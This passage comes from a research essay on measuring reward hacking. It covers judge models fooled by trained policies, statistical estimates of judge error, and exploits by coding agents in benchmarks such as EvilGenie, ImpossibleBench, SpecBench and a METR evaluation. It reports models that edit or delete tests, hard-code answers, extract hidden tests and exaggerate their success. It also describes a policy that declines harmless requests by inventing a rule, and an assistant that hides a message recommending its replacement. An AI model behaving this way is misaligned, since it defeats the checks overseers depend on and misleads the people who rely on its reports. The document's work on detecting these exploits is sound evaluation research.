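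Zhou also repeated the best-of-16 selection described earlier, but made each judge commit to its own solution first. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap between its pass rate and the hidden tests' pass rate fell from 37.8 points to 22.7. With the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew from 58.8 points to 63.7, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Even the better judge had a large gap on code. Unlike correct answers to an arithmetic question, two correct programs can differ in every line, so the judge has to decide whether the policy's program is equivalent to its own, which again requires judgment. Two good literature reviews may also share no sentences and organise the field differently. A judge that wrote its own review and passed only matching ones would fail nearly everything, and one that allowed for differences would again have to assess quality. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future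 research. A developer might still use the method for parts of a report that have one answer, for example by having the judge look up the sample size of a cited study before reading the figure in the report.

### A stronger model as a stand-in for experts

Experts are expensive, so researchers often use a stronger model instead. A study by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale shows the risk of this. Their "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the data used to train the smaller judges and later scored the policies trained against those judges.

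Policies trained with judges that reasoned before grading learned the stock response mentioned earlier, which also fooled the gold-standard judge. They declined harmless requests, invented a rule to justify this and praised their own response. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one such policy, all of which used this strategy. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target it, but the judge still failed to detect it, although a person would have noticed it at once after reading a handful of the outputs.

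The reasoning judges' training probably explains part of this. Liu and colleagues first trained them to imitate the written reasoning of the gold-standard judge, a stronger model, and the reasoning judges seem to have learned its weaknesses too. When the researchers skipped this imitation step, the policies still learned to exploit the training judge, but their exploits no longer worked on the gold-standard judge.

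The judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers didn't predict whether their exploits would also fool it. On a scale where 100 is perfect, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, and a non-reasoning judge given rubrics written by the gold-standard judge scored 89.7. Yet only the reasoning judge's exploits fooled the gold-standard judge. So a developer can't tell from a high agreement score whether a stronger model will expose a weaker judge's exploits.

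The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. The small Llama policy trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 86.2% on the harder prompts of a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, almost level with OpenAI's o3. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored much lower on that benchmark, so exploits don't always carry over to a new judge.

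A stronger model is still useful as a reference when it rejects outputs that readers would also reject, as the Claude judge did with the repeated headings in the rubric experiments. It is a particularly poor choice if it also supplied the training judge's labels or reasoning. When its scores rise together with the training judge's, someone should read some of the outputs before treating the rise as progress. A sudden jump is a good time to do this, such as the one in the Meta and Yale study, where the gold-standard scores rose sharply after climbing slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps.

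### Inferring error rates from agreement alone

Some statistical methods are designed to estimate judges' error rates without experts or an answer key. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979, for human observers. Three judges can produce eight patterns of passes and fails. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so seven are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the share of good outputs $q$, and each judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the judges' errors are independent once we know whether an output is good, and each judge is better than chance, the frequencies determine the unknowns.

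The method works because independent judges have only one reason to agree more often than chance, namely that they all respond to the truth. If $J_i$ is judge $i$'s true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, the covariance between two judges' verdicts is

$$\text{Cov}(v_1, v_2) = q(1-q)\,J_1 J_2$$

Strong agreement therefore implies accurate judges. With three judges there are three such equations, and the frequency of three-way agreement supplies the rest. But if the judges share errors, the covariance has another part:

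$$\text{Cov}(v_1, v_2) = q(1-q)\,J_1 J_2 + q\,C_{\text{good}} + (1-q)\,C_{\text{bad}}$$

Here $C_{\text{good}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are the covariances of the two judges' verdicts on good outputs and on bad ones. The method assumes that both are zero, so it counts shared errors as accuracy.

Suppose all three judges pass the 700 good reports and the same 225 of the 300 bad ones. Then 925 reports pass all three judges and 75 fail all three. About four fifths of the covariance comes from shared errors. The method still fits these data perfectly, but it estimates that 92.5% of the reports are good and that the judges never make a mistake. In fact, 70% of the reports are good and each judge has a false-positive rate of 75%.

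A good fit doesn't show that the judges err independently. With three judges, the model has as many unknowns as free frequencies, so no data are left to test that assumption. Four judges give 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns, which can reveal some kinds of shared error. The kind in this example would stay hidden however many judges were added, because judges who always give identical verdicts look the same as perfect judges.

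When Kohli applied Dawid and Skene's method to the nine judges, it gave the right label for 70.7% of the items on the main dataset, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On another dataset it did slightly better than the vote. Assuming that model judges err independently therefore seems to hurt accuracy, and several newer methods make other assumptions instead.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven judge models to rate each item ten times under three prompts. On the easier of their two datasets, ten ratings from the same judge carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In 42 settings, they then fitted a statistical model that assumed the ratings were independent. The statistical model's 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate missed the true value in all 42 settings,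 and it always underestimated the judge's total error.

Their alternative adds one parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same item. It needs at least five ratings per item instead of three, and on the easier dataset its intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. But it assumes that ratings are equally correlated for good and bad items and that the items' chances of passing follow a particular family of curves. It also works best when the judge passes good items much more often than bad ones. In the running example, exploitation has reduced the gap between those pass rates from 65 points to 21, so the method is likely to be least reliable when the developer needs it. Because it relies on repeated ratings by one judge, it can also count a mistake that the judge makes every time as a correct verdict.

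*LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the easier task of ranking models. It assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every model it scores. Under this assumption, a single judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts and is better than chance ranks the models correctly given enough data, because a better model always has a higher pass rate. With three or more score levels, the true ranking can be impossible to recover even when this assumption holds.

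Training against the judge directly violates the assumption. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the good reports from both an old policy and a new one, but passes 30% of the old policy's bad reports and 75% of the new policy's. If half of the old policy's reports are good, its pass rate is 62.5%. If only 45% of the new policy's reports are good, its pass rate is 84%, so the worse policy ranks first.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, assumes instead that every output has a single underlying quality $\theta$ and that all judges follow it, some more closely than others. The probability that judge $j$ gives at least score $k$ is

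$$P(Y_j \geq k \mid \theta) = \sigma(\alpha_j \theta - \beta_{j,k})$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\beta_{j,k}$ describes how strict the judge is, and $\alpha_j$ how closely its scores follow $\theta$. The method estimates all of these from the scores alone and gives more weight to judges with a high $\alpha_j$. On a set of 1,600 news summaries, this raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.521 for a plain average to 0.556.

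That is a useful gain on ordinary text, but $\theta$ measures whatever the judges have in common. If four of five judges overrate confident reports, $\theta$ will partly measure confidence. The fifth judge, which is not affected by confident tone, will then seem unreliable and get less weight. Ahn also describes CARE, which tries to separate quality from other influences on the scores, and another method that models the dependence between each pair of judges. Both can represent shared errors, but they need further assumptions to identify which common influence is quality. Xu and colleagues met the same obstacle with length.

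*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independence altogether because language models share training texts, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods. Without a replacement, any share of good reports from 0% to 100% is compatible with the judges' votes. Further assumptions can narrow this range, but the votes can't confirm them. Ameur and colleagues likewise recommend reporting a set of possible values when a judge can barely distinguish good work from bad, or when its calibration data don't cover the new outputs.

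A few expert ratings can rule out many of these possibilities. In the example with 925 unanimous passes, Dawid and Skene's method implies that none of those reports is bad, when in fact 24% are. If an expert reads ten of them, chosen at random, she has a 94% chance of finding at least one bad report, and one is enough to show that the judges share errors.

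## Why exploits of code graders are easier to count

Exploits in code are easier to count than exploits in essays, which can also make them look more common. A *coding agent* is a language model that edits files and runs commands, and its grader is usually a set of automatic tests. An agent can pass those tests in many ways without writing a working program, but most of them involve a specific act that leaves evidence. An expert who reads a research report has to decide whether it is good, which is often harder than checking whether an agent changed the tests.

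### Files and commands as evidence

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each problem came in a folder with a description, a template for the solution, a file of test cases and a script that ran them. The agent could edit all four files. It could solve the problem, write a program that looked up the expected answers, or change the script so that every test passed.

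Comparing the files before and after a run reveals any change to the tests, and a reader who suspects a hard-coded answer can point to the line that contains it. When a judge overrates confident prose in an essay, a reader usually can't point to one sentence as the exploit, because the confidence runs through the whole text.

Even when a trace clearly shows that an agent edited the tests, someone has to decide whether the edit was an exploit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, changed the test script once and deleted it in another 3.4% of runs. An automatic count of edits would give a rate of 4.1%. Gabor and colleagues report 0.7%, which leaves out the deletions, because the solutions in those runs were correct and they think the agent had learned to tidy up after itself. The program was also correct in the run with the changed script, so the rate would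 be zero if an exploit means a score without quality.

Exploits can also be counted from the record of an agent's commands. Rogero describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. A model read the agent's steps and judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. No test of the finished program could have revealed this, because a copied fix works as well as an original one.

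Developers can also keep such records and use them to check their monitors. In October 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, released MALT, a labelled set of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks (METR, 2025). Anyone can run a monitor on these transcripts and compare its output with the labels.

Logs can also reveal some exploits in research writing. If an agent searched for papers before writing a literature review, a developer could use its log to count the papers it cited without opening. But when a model writes financial advice from memory, it leaves only the advice, with no logged command that would show it flattered the client.

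### Running the tests again

If an agent has changed the tests, the developer can restore the originals and run them on the same program. If the score drops, the tampering had inflated it. This is how Gabor and colleagues knew that Gemini's program was correct even though Gemini had changed the script.

The developer can also close a loophole and repeat the evaluation. NIST, the US standards institute, cites a case in which Scale AI caught models searching the web for the answers to test questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many of these tests, performance fell by about 15%. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate material there, but the comparison still puts an upper limit on how much that loophole could have raised performance.

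When a model tampers with tests, the developer can simply restore the originals. With an essay, nobody has altered the judge, so she has no original to restore. She can delete a suspicious paragraph, but unlike with the tests, she then has to decide whether what she removed deserved any credit.

### Hidden tests

A program that stores the answers to the visible tests should fail new ones. Gabor and colleagues therefore held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and treated a program as suspect if it passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

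Across Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, this flagged nine of 435 programs on the problems with sound tests. Human reviewers classed two as exploits, four as honest attempts that had missed something, and three as *heuristic solutions*, which work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. The researchers knew of five exploits, so the hidden tests missed three. Two of those three failed even the visible tests, and the third was Gemini's correct program. Three other heuristic solutions passed all the visible and hidden tests.

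Model judges, which read the problem and the finished program, did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every known exploit by Codex and Claude Code and raised one false alarm. It did much better than the judges in earlier sections, but it only had to recognise a suspicious program, not rate its quality. The data contained only 12 positive examples, and people carefully reviewed only the problems that some method had flagged, so these figures would leave out any exploits that every method missed.

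In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) apply hidden tests to much larger programs. Their 30 tasks range from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine the same features the way a user would. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and treat any positive gap as exploitation.

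One of their cases is clearly an exploit. Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that picked among Codex's attempts chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

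But Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent's features worked separately but failed together. One type of database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest agent can easily produce such a gap. Suppose a program has four features that each work 90% of the time, independently of one another. Tests of one feature pass 90% of the time, but tests that need all four pass only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. The gap is 24 points even though the agent did its best, whereas a program that doesn't work at all has a gap of zero.

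Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project. Nobody had tuned it to SpecBench's visible tests, yet it had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs. Accepting invalid programs is a fault and a good reason to keep hidden tests, but few people would call it cheating.

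The same caution applies to their finding that the largest gaps grow by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Large programs have more parts that can fail together, so a developer can use the trend to judge how little to trust the visible tests, but not to estimate how often agents exploit them.

An earlier version of the study used a similar rule for attempts to speed up code for graphics chips. An optimisation counted as an exploit if it made the code faster in isolation but didn't speed up the training of a full model. By this rule, 73.8% were exploits. But a genuine improvement could easily meet it too, if the improved part takes up little of the total running time.

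For an essay, the closest equivalent is a rubric with some criteria kept out of training. This would reveal a policy that had memorised a checklist. But the judge would still have to decide whether the essay met the hidden criteria, and a bias toward confident prose would raise those scores too. If the essay is a literature review, the developer could instead list five papers that any good review of the topic must discuss and automatically search the essay for them. That check doesn't depend on a judge's impression, but it doesn't test whether the essay shows an understanding of the papers.

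### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of the doubt about intentions and partial success by making the tests contradict the task. For example, the agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but a changed test requires the function to reject 7. The agent's instructions are to follow the description and to stop and report any flawed tests. An honest agent should therefore score zero, so the pass rate is the exploit rate.

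Zhong and colleagues either altered one expected answer in a test or kept the original test and added a contradictory one. They did this for LiveCodeBench and for SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in open-source projects. The table shows results for GPT-5, a model from 2025.

| Tasks | Change to the tests | Instructions | GPT-5's exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One answer altered | Strict | 76% |
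| SWE-bench | Contradictory test added | Strict | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Contradictory test added | Looser | 66% |
| LiveCodeBench | One answer altered | Strict | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contradictory test added | Strict | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contradictory test added | Loose | 92% |

The six figures measure the same kind of event for the same model but range from 1% to 92%. None of them shows how often GPT-5 exploits tests in ordinary work, where it can often pass honestly. They are more useful for comparing instructions. On LiveCodeBench, the strict wording nearly eliminated the exploits without significantly changing performance on the original problems.

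The rule that every pass is an exploit also needs checking, because a model made the changes to the tests. Of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, 8.8% accepted either the original fix or no fix at all. Zhong and colleagues removed these tasks, but they could not run the same check on LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

Researchers who know which runs contain exploits can also measure what share of them a monitor catches. Model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where agents work across many files. So the nearly perfect results of the judge in *EvilGenie*, which read single programs for contest problems, probably overstate how well monitors work on large projects.

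The two ways of counting also lead to opposite conclusions about more capable models. Rogero points out that these models generally exploited the impossible tests more often, though not within the Claude family, while in SpecBench they had smaller gaps. This makes sense if the benchmarks measure different things, since a more capable model can both find more ways around a contradictory test and write large programs whose parts work together.

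A developer could set impossible writing tasks, such as summarizing a paper that doesn't exist or reviewing the trials of a treatment that nobody has tried. Any confident summary or review would be invented, so she could count it as an exploit if the judge passed it. She could also request advice but leave out a fact that the answer depends on, such as the interest rate on the client's mortgage, and count the responses that made a firm recommendation without requesting that fact. These tasks would catch invention and false certainty but not padding or flattery, because an honest essay on an ordinary topic can deserve a high score, and the developer doesn't know how high.

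### When the exploit is a matter of degree

Some exploits in *BAITBENCH*, the test with optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, are much less distinct than others. Agents build models that predict one column of a table from the rest. They can see their score on a public test set, while the researchers also compute a score on a hidden one. In two of the three tasks, the public test set overlaps with the training data, so an agent can look up answers it should have predicted, though only for the public set.

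In the third task, every label is a coin flip, so no method can really exceed 50% accuracy, and an honest agent should report that it found nothing. But an agent that tries many methods and keeps the one with the best public score will seem to have found something. The smallest version has 20 public test rows, and the best of 20 unrelated ways of guessing would get about 70% of them right by luck. Trying several methods and keeping the best is normal practice in machine learning, so it is hard to say when this becomes an exploit.

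Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, assessed 1,258 runs by seven agents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.872 overall but 0.52 on the coin-flip task. On the two tasks with a lookup, GPT-5.4 flagged 659 runs, and Claude flagged 640 of those and no others. On the coin flips, GPT-5.4 flagged 88 runs and Claude flagged 49, with 41 in common. The researchers attribute the disagreement to different thresholds for what counts as noise.

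The plain agreement rate makes the judges look much more consistent than they are, because both cleared most runs. They gave the same verdict on 86.4% of the coin-flip runs, but two judges who flagged runs at random at the same rates would agree on about 72%.

The evidence also differed between tasks. In all 41 runs that both judges flagged on the coin-flip task, the evidence was the agent's sequence of steps, not anything directly visible in the submitted code. The human check mentioned earlier doesn't settle which judge was right, because it covered mainly hard cases rather than a random sample.

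Exploits in writing are usually more like the coin flips than the lookups. If a policy drafts an essay ten times and submits the version the judge scores highest, that version's lead over the others reflects both real quality and whatever the judge overrates, as in Zhou's best-of-16 test. The judges in *BAITBENCH* disagreed even though they could see each run's hidden score, and an essay has no such score.

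### Passing code that is still wrong

Counts of exploits in code also miss cases, because working code has to do more than pass tests. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, work on real software issues, and it passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR then read a subset of its changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted as they were. An agent that leaves such faults may not have exploited anything, but a developer who trains on the tests alone gives it full reward for code that a maintainer would reject.

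Heuristic solutions fall between an honest failure and an exploit. Some solve small inputs properly but, for large ones, return a fixed answer that is usually right. Gabor and colleagues classify heuristic solutions as undesirable but not as reward hacking. On the problems with sound tests, Claude Code stored answers for test cases in 2.1% of runs and wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7%. Its exploit rate is therefore 2.1%, or 22.8% if heuristic solutions count as exploits. Most of the heuristic solutions failed the visible tests, so the higher figure would fall if only solutions that passed those tests counted.

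Faulty tests can raise the count instead. For nine of the 154 problems, the tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex stored answers for four of these nine and Claude Code for three, which are far higher rates than on the other problems. Including or excluding a few problems with faulty tests can therefore change the published rate considerably.

### Three results from one evaluation

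The rule for scoring exploits can greatly affect an evaluation's result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

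METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same evaluation.

| Treatment of detected exploits | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts exploits as failures. This gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly but took a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits the model with answers it got by cheating. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. An exploit that METR failed to detect would also count as a success under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

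These results depend on how cheating is defined and detected. NIST defines it more broadly than METR, counting any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions didn't forbid it. If an agent finds the fix for a bug in the later history of the same project, which no rule forbids, NIST would count this as cheating because the evaluator wanted to know whether the agent could repair the bug. A count based only on explicit rules would leave it out. Evaluators can usually say what a coding task should measure, but people may disagree about what an essay task should measure.

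### Agents that overstate their success

An agent can also mislead the person who reads its account of the work. Rogero describes an August 2026 study by the research group Transluce that used transcripts of real coding sessions to look for agents that misrepresented their success or weakened the monitoring or review of their work. In one public collection of transcripts, each behavior had severe cases, meaning flagrant or highly consequential ones, in nearly 2% of sessions.

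An agent's misleading report about its own work is the coding exploit that most resembles a persuasive essay, because it is prose aimed at a reader. It is still easier to count, since if an agent reports that all the tests pass, the transcript shows whether it ran them and what the result was. Less specific claims need more interpretation. For example, "The feature works" may be an exaggeration if the agent tried only one input. The count of severe cases also depends on how much harm or persistence a reader requires before calling a case severe.

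A judge that sees only the agent's final message can't check any of this, and a developer who trains on that judge's verdicts would reward false reports of success. Giving the judge the full transcript could prevent some of these errors. When a model writes an essay or advice without tools, there may be no record of actions to compare with the text.

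## How unequal detection distorts comparisons between coding and other tasks

A developer who finds exploits in 4.5% of a policy's programs and 2% of its advice might conclude that coding is the bigger problem. But she has counted only the exploits that her methods found, and methods that work well on code may miss most exploits in advice. Let $t$ be the true exploit rate, $R$ the detection recall, and $F$ the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean outputs that the method wrongly flags. The observed rate is then

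$$o = tR + (1-t)F$$

Suppose a model exploits its judge in 5% of coding tasks and 10% of advice tasks, and a reviewer looks for these exploits without raising any false alarms. Exploits in code often leave traces in files and logs, so the reviewer finds 90% of them, but finds only 20% of those in advice. The observed rates are 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, for code and 0.10 × 0.2, or 2%, for advice. Advice has twice the exploit rate of code but appears to have less than half the rate. At these detection rates, the true rate for advice would have to be more than 4.5 times the rate for code before advice looked worse.

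Unequal detection also affects limits on exploit rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the equation above to convert a limit on a model's true failure rate into a limit on the rate measured with an imperfect judge. If a developer wants to keep the true exploit rate below 5%, it should set the observed limit at 4.5% for code and 1% for advice. A single observed limit of 5% would allow true rates of up to 5.6% for code and 25% for advice.

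### False alarms push the other way

Now suppose the developer measures advice by having a second judge re-score it, and counts every rejection as an exploit. The second judge catches half of the exploits but also rejects 15% of the clean advice. If the true rate is 3%, she observes

$$0.03 \times 0.5 + 0.97 \times 0.15 = 0.16$$

or 16%. About nine in ten of the flagged answers are clean. Advice now appears more than three times as bad as code, although its true exploit rate is lower.

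A false-alarm rate of 15% is realistic. Before training in the Scale AI study, GPT-4o-mini was more generous than the panel in about 10% to 20% of its verdicts, and a simple count of disagreements would have included all of these. The choice of judge also matters a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, cites a test of 18 judges on difficult, disputed rubric criteria. Their accuracy, with passes and fails weighted equally, ranged from 56% to 85%.

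*PROBE* (2026) contains an extreme example of a judge overcounting violations. A model judge checked whether agents had broken any of four written rules, and two of the researchers labelled the same cases. In the 207 cases where the researchers agreed, they found violations in 20% and the judge in 77%. The judge missed only 4 of the 42 real violations (90% recall), but it also flagged 121 of the 165 clean cases.

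The direction of the bias depends on what the developer counts. An auditor who counts only exploits she can name will miss many but raise few false alarms, so her rate will usually be too low. A count of disagreements between judges can easily be too high because it includes ordinary differences of opinion. Auditing both code and advice will tend to make code look worse, while auditing code but counting judge disagreements on advice can make advice look worse.

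Counting only the growth in disagreement, as Yang and colleagues recommend, removes the constant part of the false alarms but brings back the first bias. In the example, the second judge would have flagged 15% of the advice before training, when there were no exploits, and flags 16.05% afterwards. The increase is $t(R-F)$, or 0.03 × 0.35, which is about one percentage point. The true exploit rate is 3%, about three times that increase, even if recall and the false-alarm rate haven't changed.

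### Whether recall is higher for code

The first example's assumption that exploits are easier to find in code doesn't hold for every detection method. It is plausible when a developer can compare files or rerun tests. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same instructions for detecting exploits in 5,021 recorded outputs from six datasets. Two of the datasets contained long records of agents using tools, mostly for software tasks. The four strongest models with complete results found a smaller share of the exploits in these two datasets than in the other four, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

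This isn't a clean comparison of code with prose, because the other datasets also include coding tasks, mostly much shorter ones. Quan and colleagues stress that the two groups differ in length, type of task and labelling method. Some of the prose exploits were also unusually easy to recognise. In one task, the model was asked to write a recommendation letter and told that its score depended partly on how many positive words it used, so anyone who reads the instructions can guess why the letter is full of superlatives.

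The detectors' false-alarm rates also varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the clean outputs, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. If 5% of a policy's outputs were exploits, false alarms alone would add about 2 percentage points to the observed rate with Gemini and 34 with GPT-5 Nano.

Recall also varies within coding. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), the source of one of the two agent datasets, reports that exploits are much harder for models to detect when they depend on the meaning of the task than when they show in the form of the code. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers inserted exploits into real records of agents' commands and asked models to locate them. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the exploits on average, the second-highest recall of any model tested, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were exploits.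 A recall of 0.9 for code is therefore reasonable for altered test files but too optimistic for a model reading a long log.

### Unequal checking in medicine

Medical researchers have long had to deal with unequal detection. In the United States, recorded cases of prostate cancer rose sharply in the early 1990s after doctors introduced a screening test, and fell after a national panel advised against routine screening in 2012. Deaths did not follow the same pattern. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) uses the term *surveillance bias* for mistaking such changes in recorded cases for changes in the actual risk.

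The effect can be large. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of patients who received drugs to prevent blood clots. Some hospitals looked for clots only when a patient had symptoms, while others scanned patients routinely, in one case twice a week. The share of patients found to have clots ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how intensively the hospitals looked. A study of knee fractures, *Preoperative prevalence and risk factors for thromboembolic events following tibial plateau fractures*, had the same problem with its two groups of patients, and cautions that its result compares two diagnostic strategies rather than two populations. Comparing an exploit rate from hidden tests with one from human readers has much the same problem.

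Tancredi and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, counting events that are hard to miss, such as deaths or advanced cancers. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* partly supports this. In 16 studies, hospitals that scanned a larger share of patients found more lung clots overall, but the share scanned had no clear relationship with the rate of larger clots. A developer could similarly compare only severe exploits, such as programs that don't work at all and reports that invent their main finding. This is less reliable than for clots, because training against a judge rewards exploits that the judge can't detect, however severe they are.

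Unequal checking can also make recall look too high. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

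But each biopsy after a normal scan represents ten patients. If the patients with biopsies are typical of others with the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan detects only 57% of cancers. The correction is fragile, as the paper's title suggests. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 87%.

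Research on coding exploits can have the same flaw. *EvilGenie*, for example, bases its GPT-5 results on a careful review of only the flagged problems. Estimating recall properly would also have required reviewing a random sample of the unflagged ones.

Medical researchers use the term *differential verification* when they check some patients against one standard and the rest against another. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Doctors examined the blood vessels of 57 directly, and for the other 74 they relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, this can bias results in either direction. A developer who uses hidden tests for code and expert opinion for advice also uses two standards, and she can't tell from the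 two exploitation rates alone which one is too high.

### Reporting a range

Epidemiologists can correct each group's observed rate for that group's error rates using the Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier, which in this notation is $t = (o - F)/(R - F)$.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated rate to 2.4%.

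That one false positive accounts for most of the correction. Without it, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and with two false positives it would have been −1%, which is impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the method often gives negative rates, and they criticise analyses that treat a test's error rates as exactly known. When exploits are rare, a developer therefore needs many clean outputs to measure the false positive rate. By the rule of three, finding no false positives in about 300 clean outputs would show that the rate is probably below 1%.

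When there is no good measurement of the error rates, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values. For example, recall might be between 0.8 and 0.95 for code and between 0.1 and 0.5 for advice.

| | Observed rate | True rate with no false alarms | True rate if 1% of clean outputs are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.5% | 4.7–5.6% | 3.7–4.4% |
| Advice | 2% | 4–20% | 2–11% |

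With no false alarms, exploits could be anywhere from slightly less common in advice than in code to about four times as common. The ranges would be wider if they included sampling error. If a method flags exploits more often than clean outputs, its false-alarm rate can't exceed the observed rate, so it wrongly flags at most 2% of clean advice.

She may not need to know recall precisely to tell whether code or advice has the higher true rate. If there are no false alarms and recall for code is at least 0.8, the true rate for code is at most 5.6%, so advice has the higher rate if its recall is below about 0.35. But if recall for code could be as low as 0.42, the lowest figure for the monitors in *ImpossibleBench*, the true rate for code could be as high as 10.7%. She would then have to show that recall for advice was below about 0.19 to be sure that advice had the higher rate.

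### A study that uses rules in both domains

Another way to reduce the problem is to design tasks in which exploits are easy to detect in every domain. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, created eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something that its developers or users don't want. They count three of these as coding. Two of the three, one with easy programming problems and one with hard ones, include a test that expects a wrong answer. In the third, the model summarises articles from a set of files, one of which is empty. It exploits the task if it invents a summary for the empty file.

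The other five settings don't involve coding:

- A customer-service bot can withhold a rating link from angry customers.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it.
- A sales agent can record an invalid sale to reach its quota.
- In a multiple-choice test, the model can pick a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly.
- In another, it can choose a harmful action that earns a high reward.

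Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose in all four, by 32% to 170% of its starting value. The average relative increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding settings. They suggest that the increase may have been larger in coding settings because much of the training used coding tasks. The models may have learned similar exploits during that training, or their ordinary reasoning may have carried over in a way that made exploits more likely. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

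These percentages are relative increases, so they don't show that exploits are more common in coding. A rise from 1% to 4% is an increase of 300%, but it adds fewer exploits than a rise from 20% to 29%. In a separate test of leading models, the three settings with the highest average exploit rates were the easy programming problems and two non-coding tasks (one of the multiple-choice tests and the sales task). The starting rate in one coding setting, the article task, may also have been low because some models made too little progress on the task before reasoning training to be able to exploit it.

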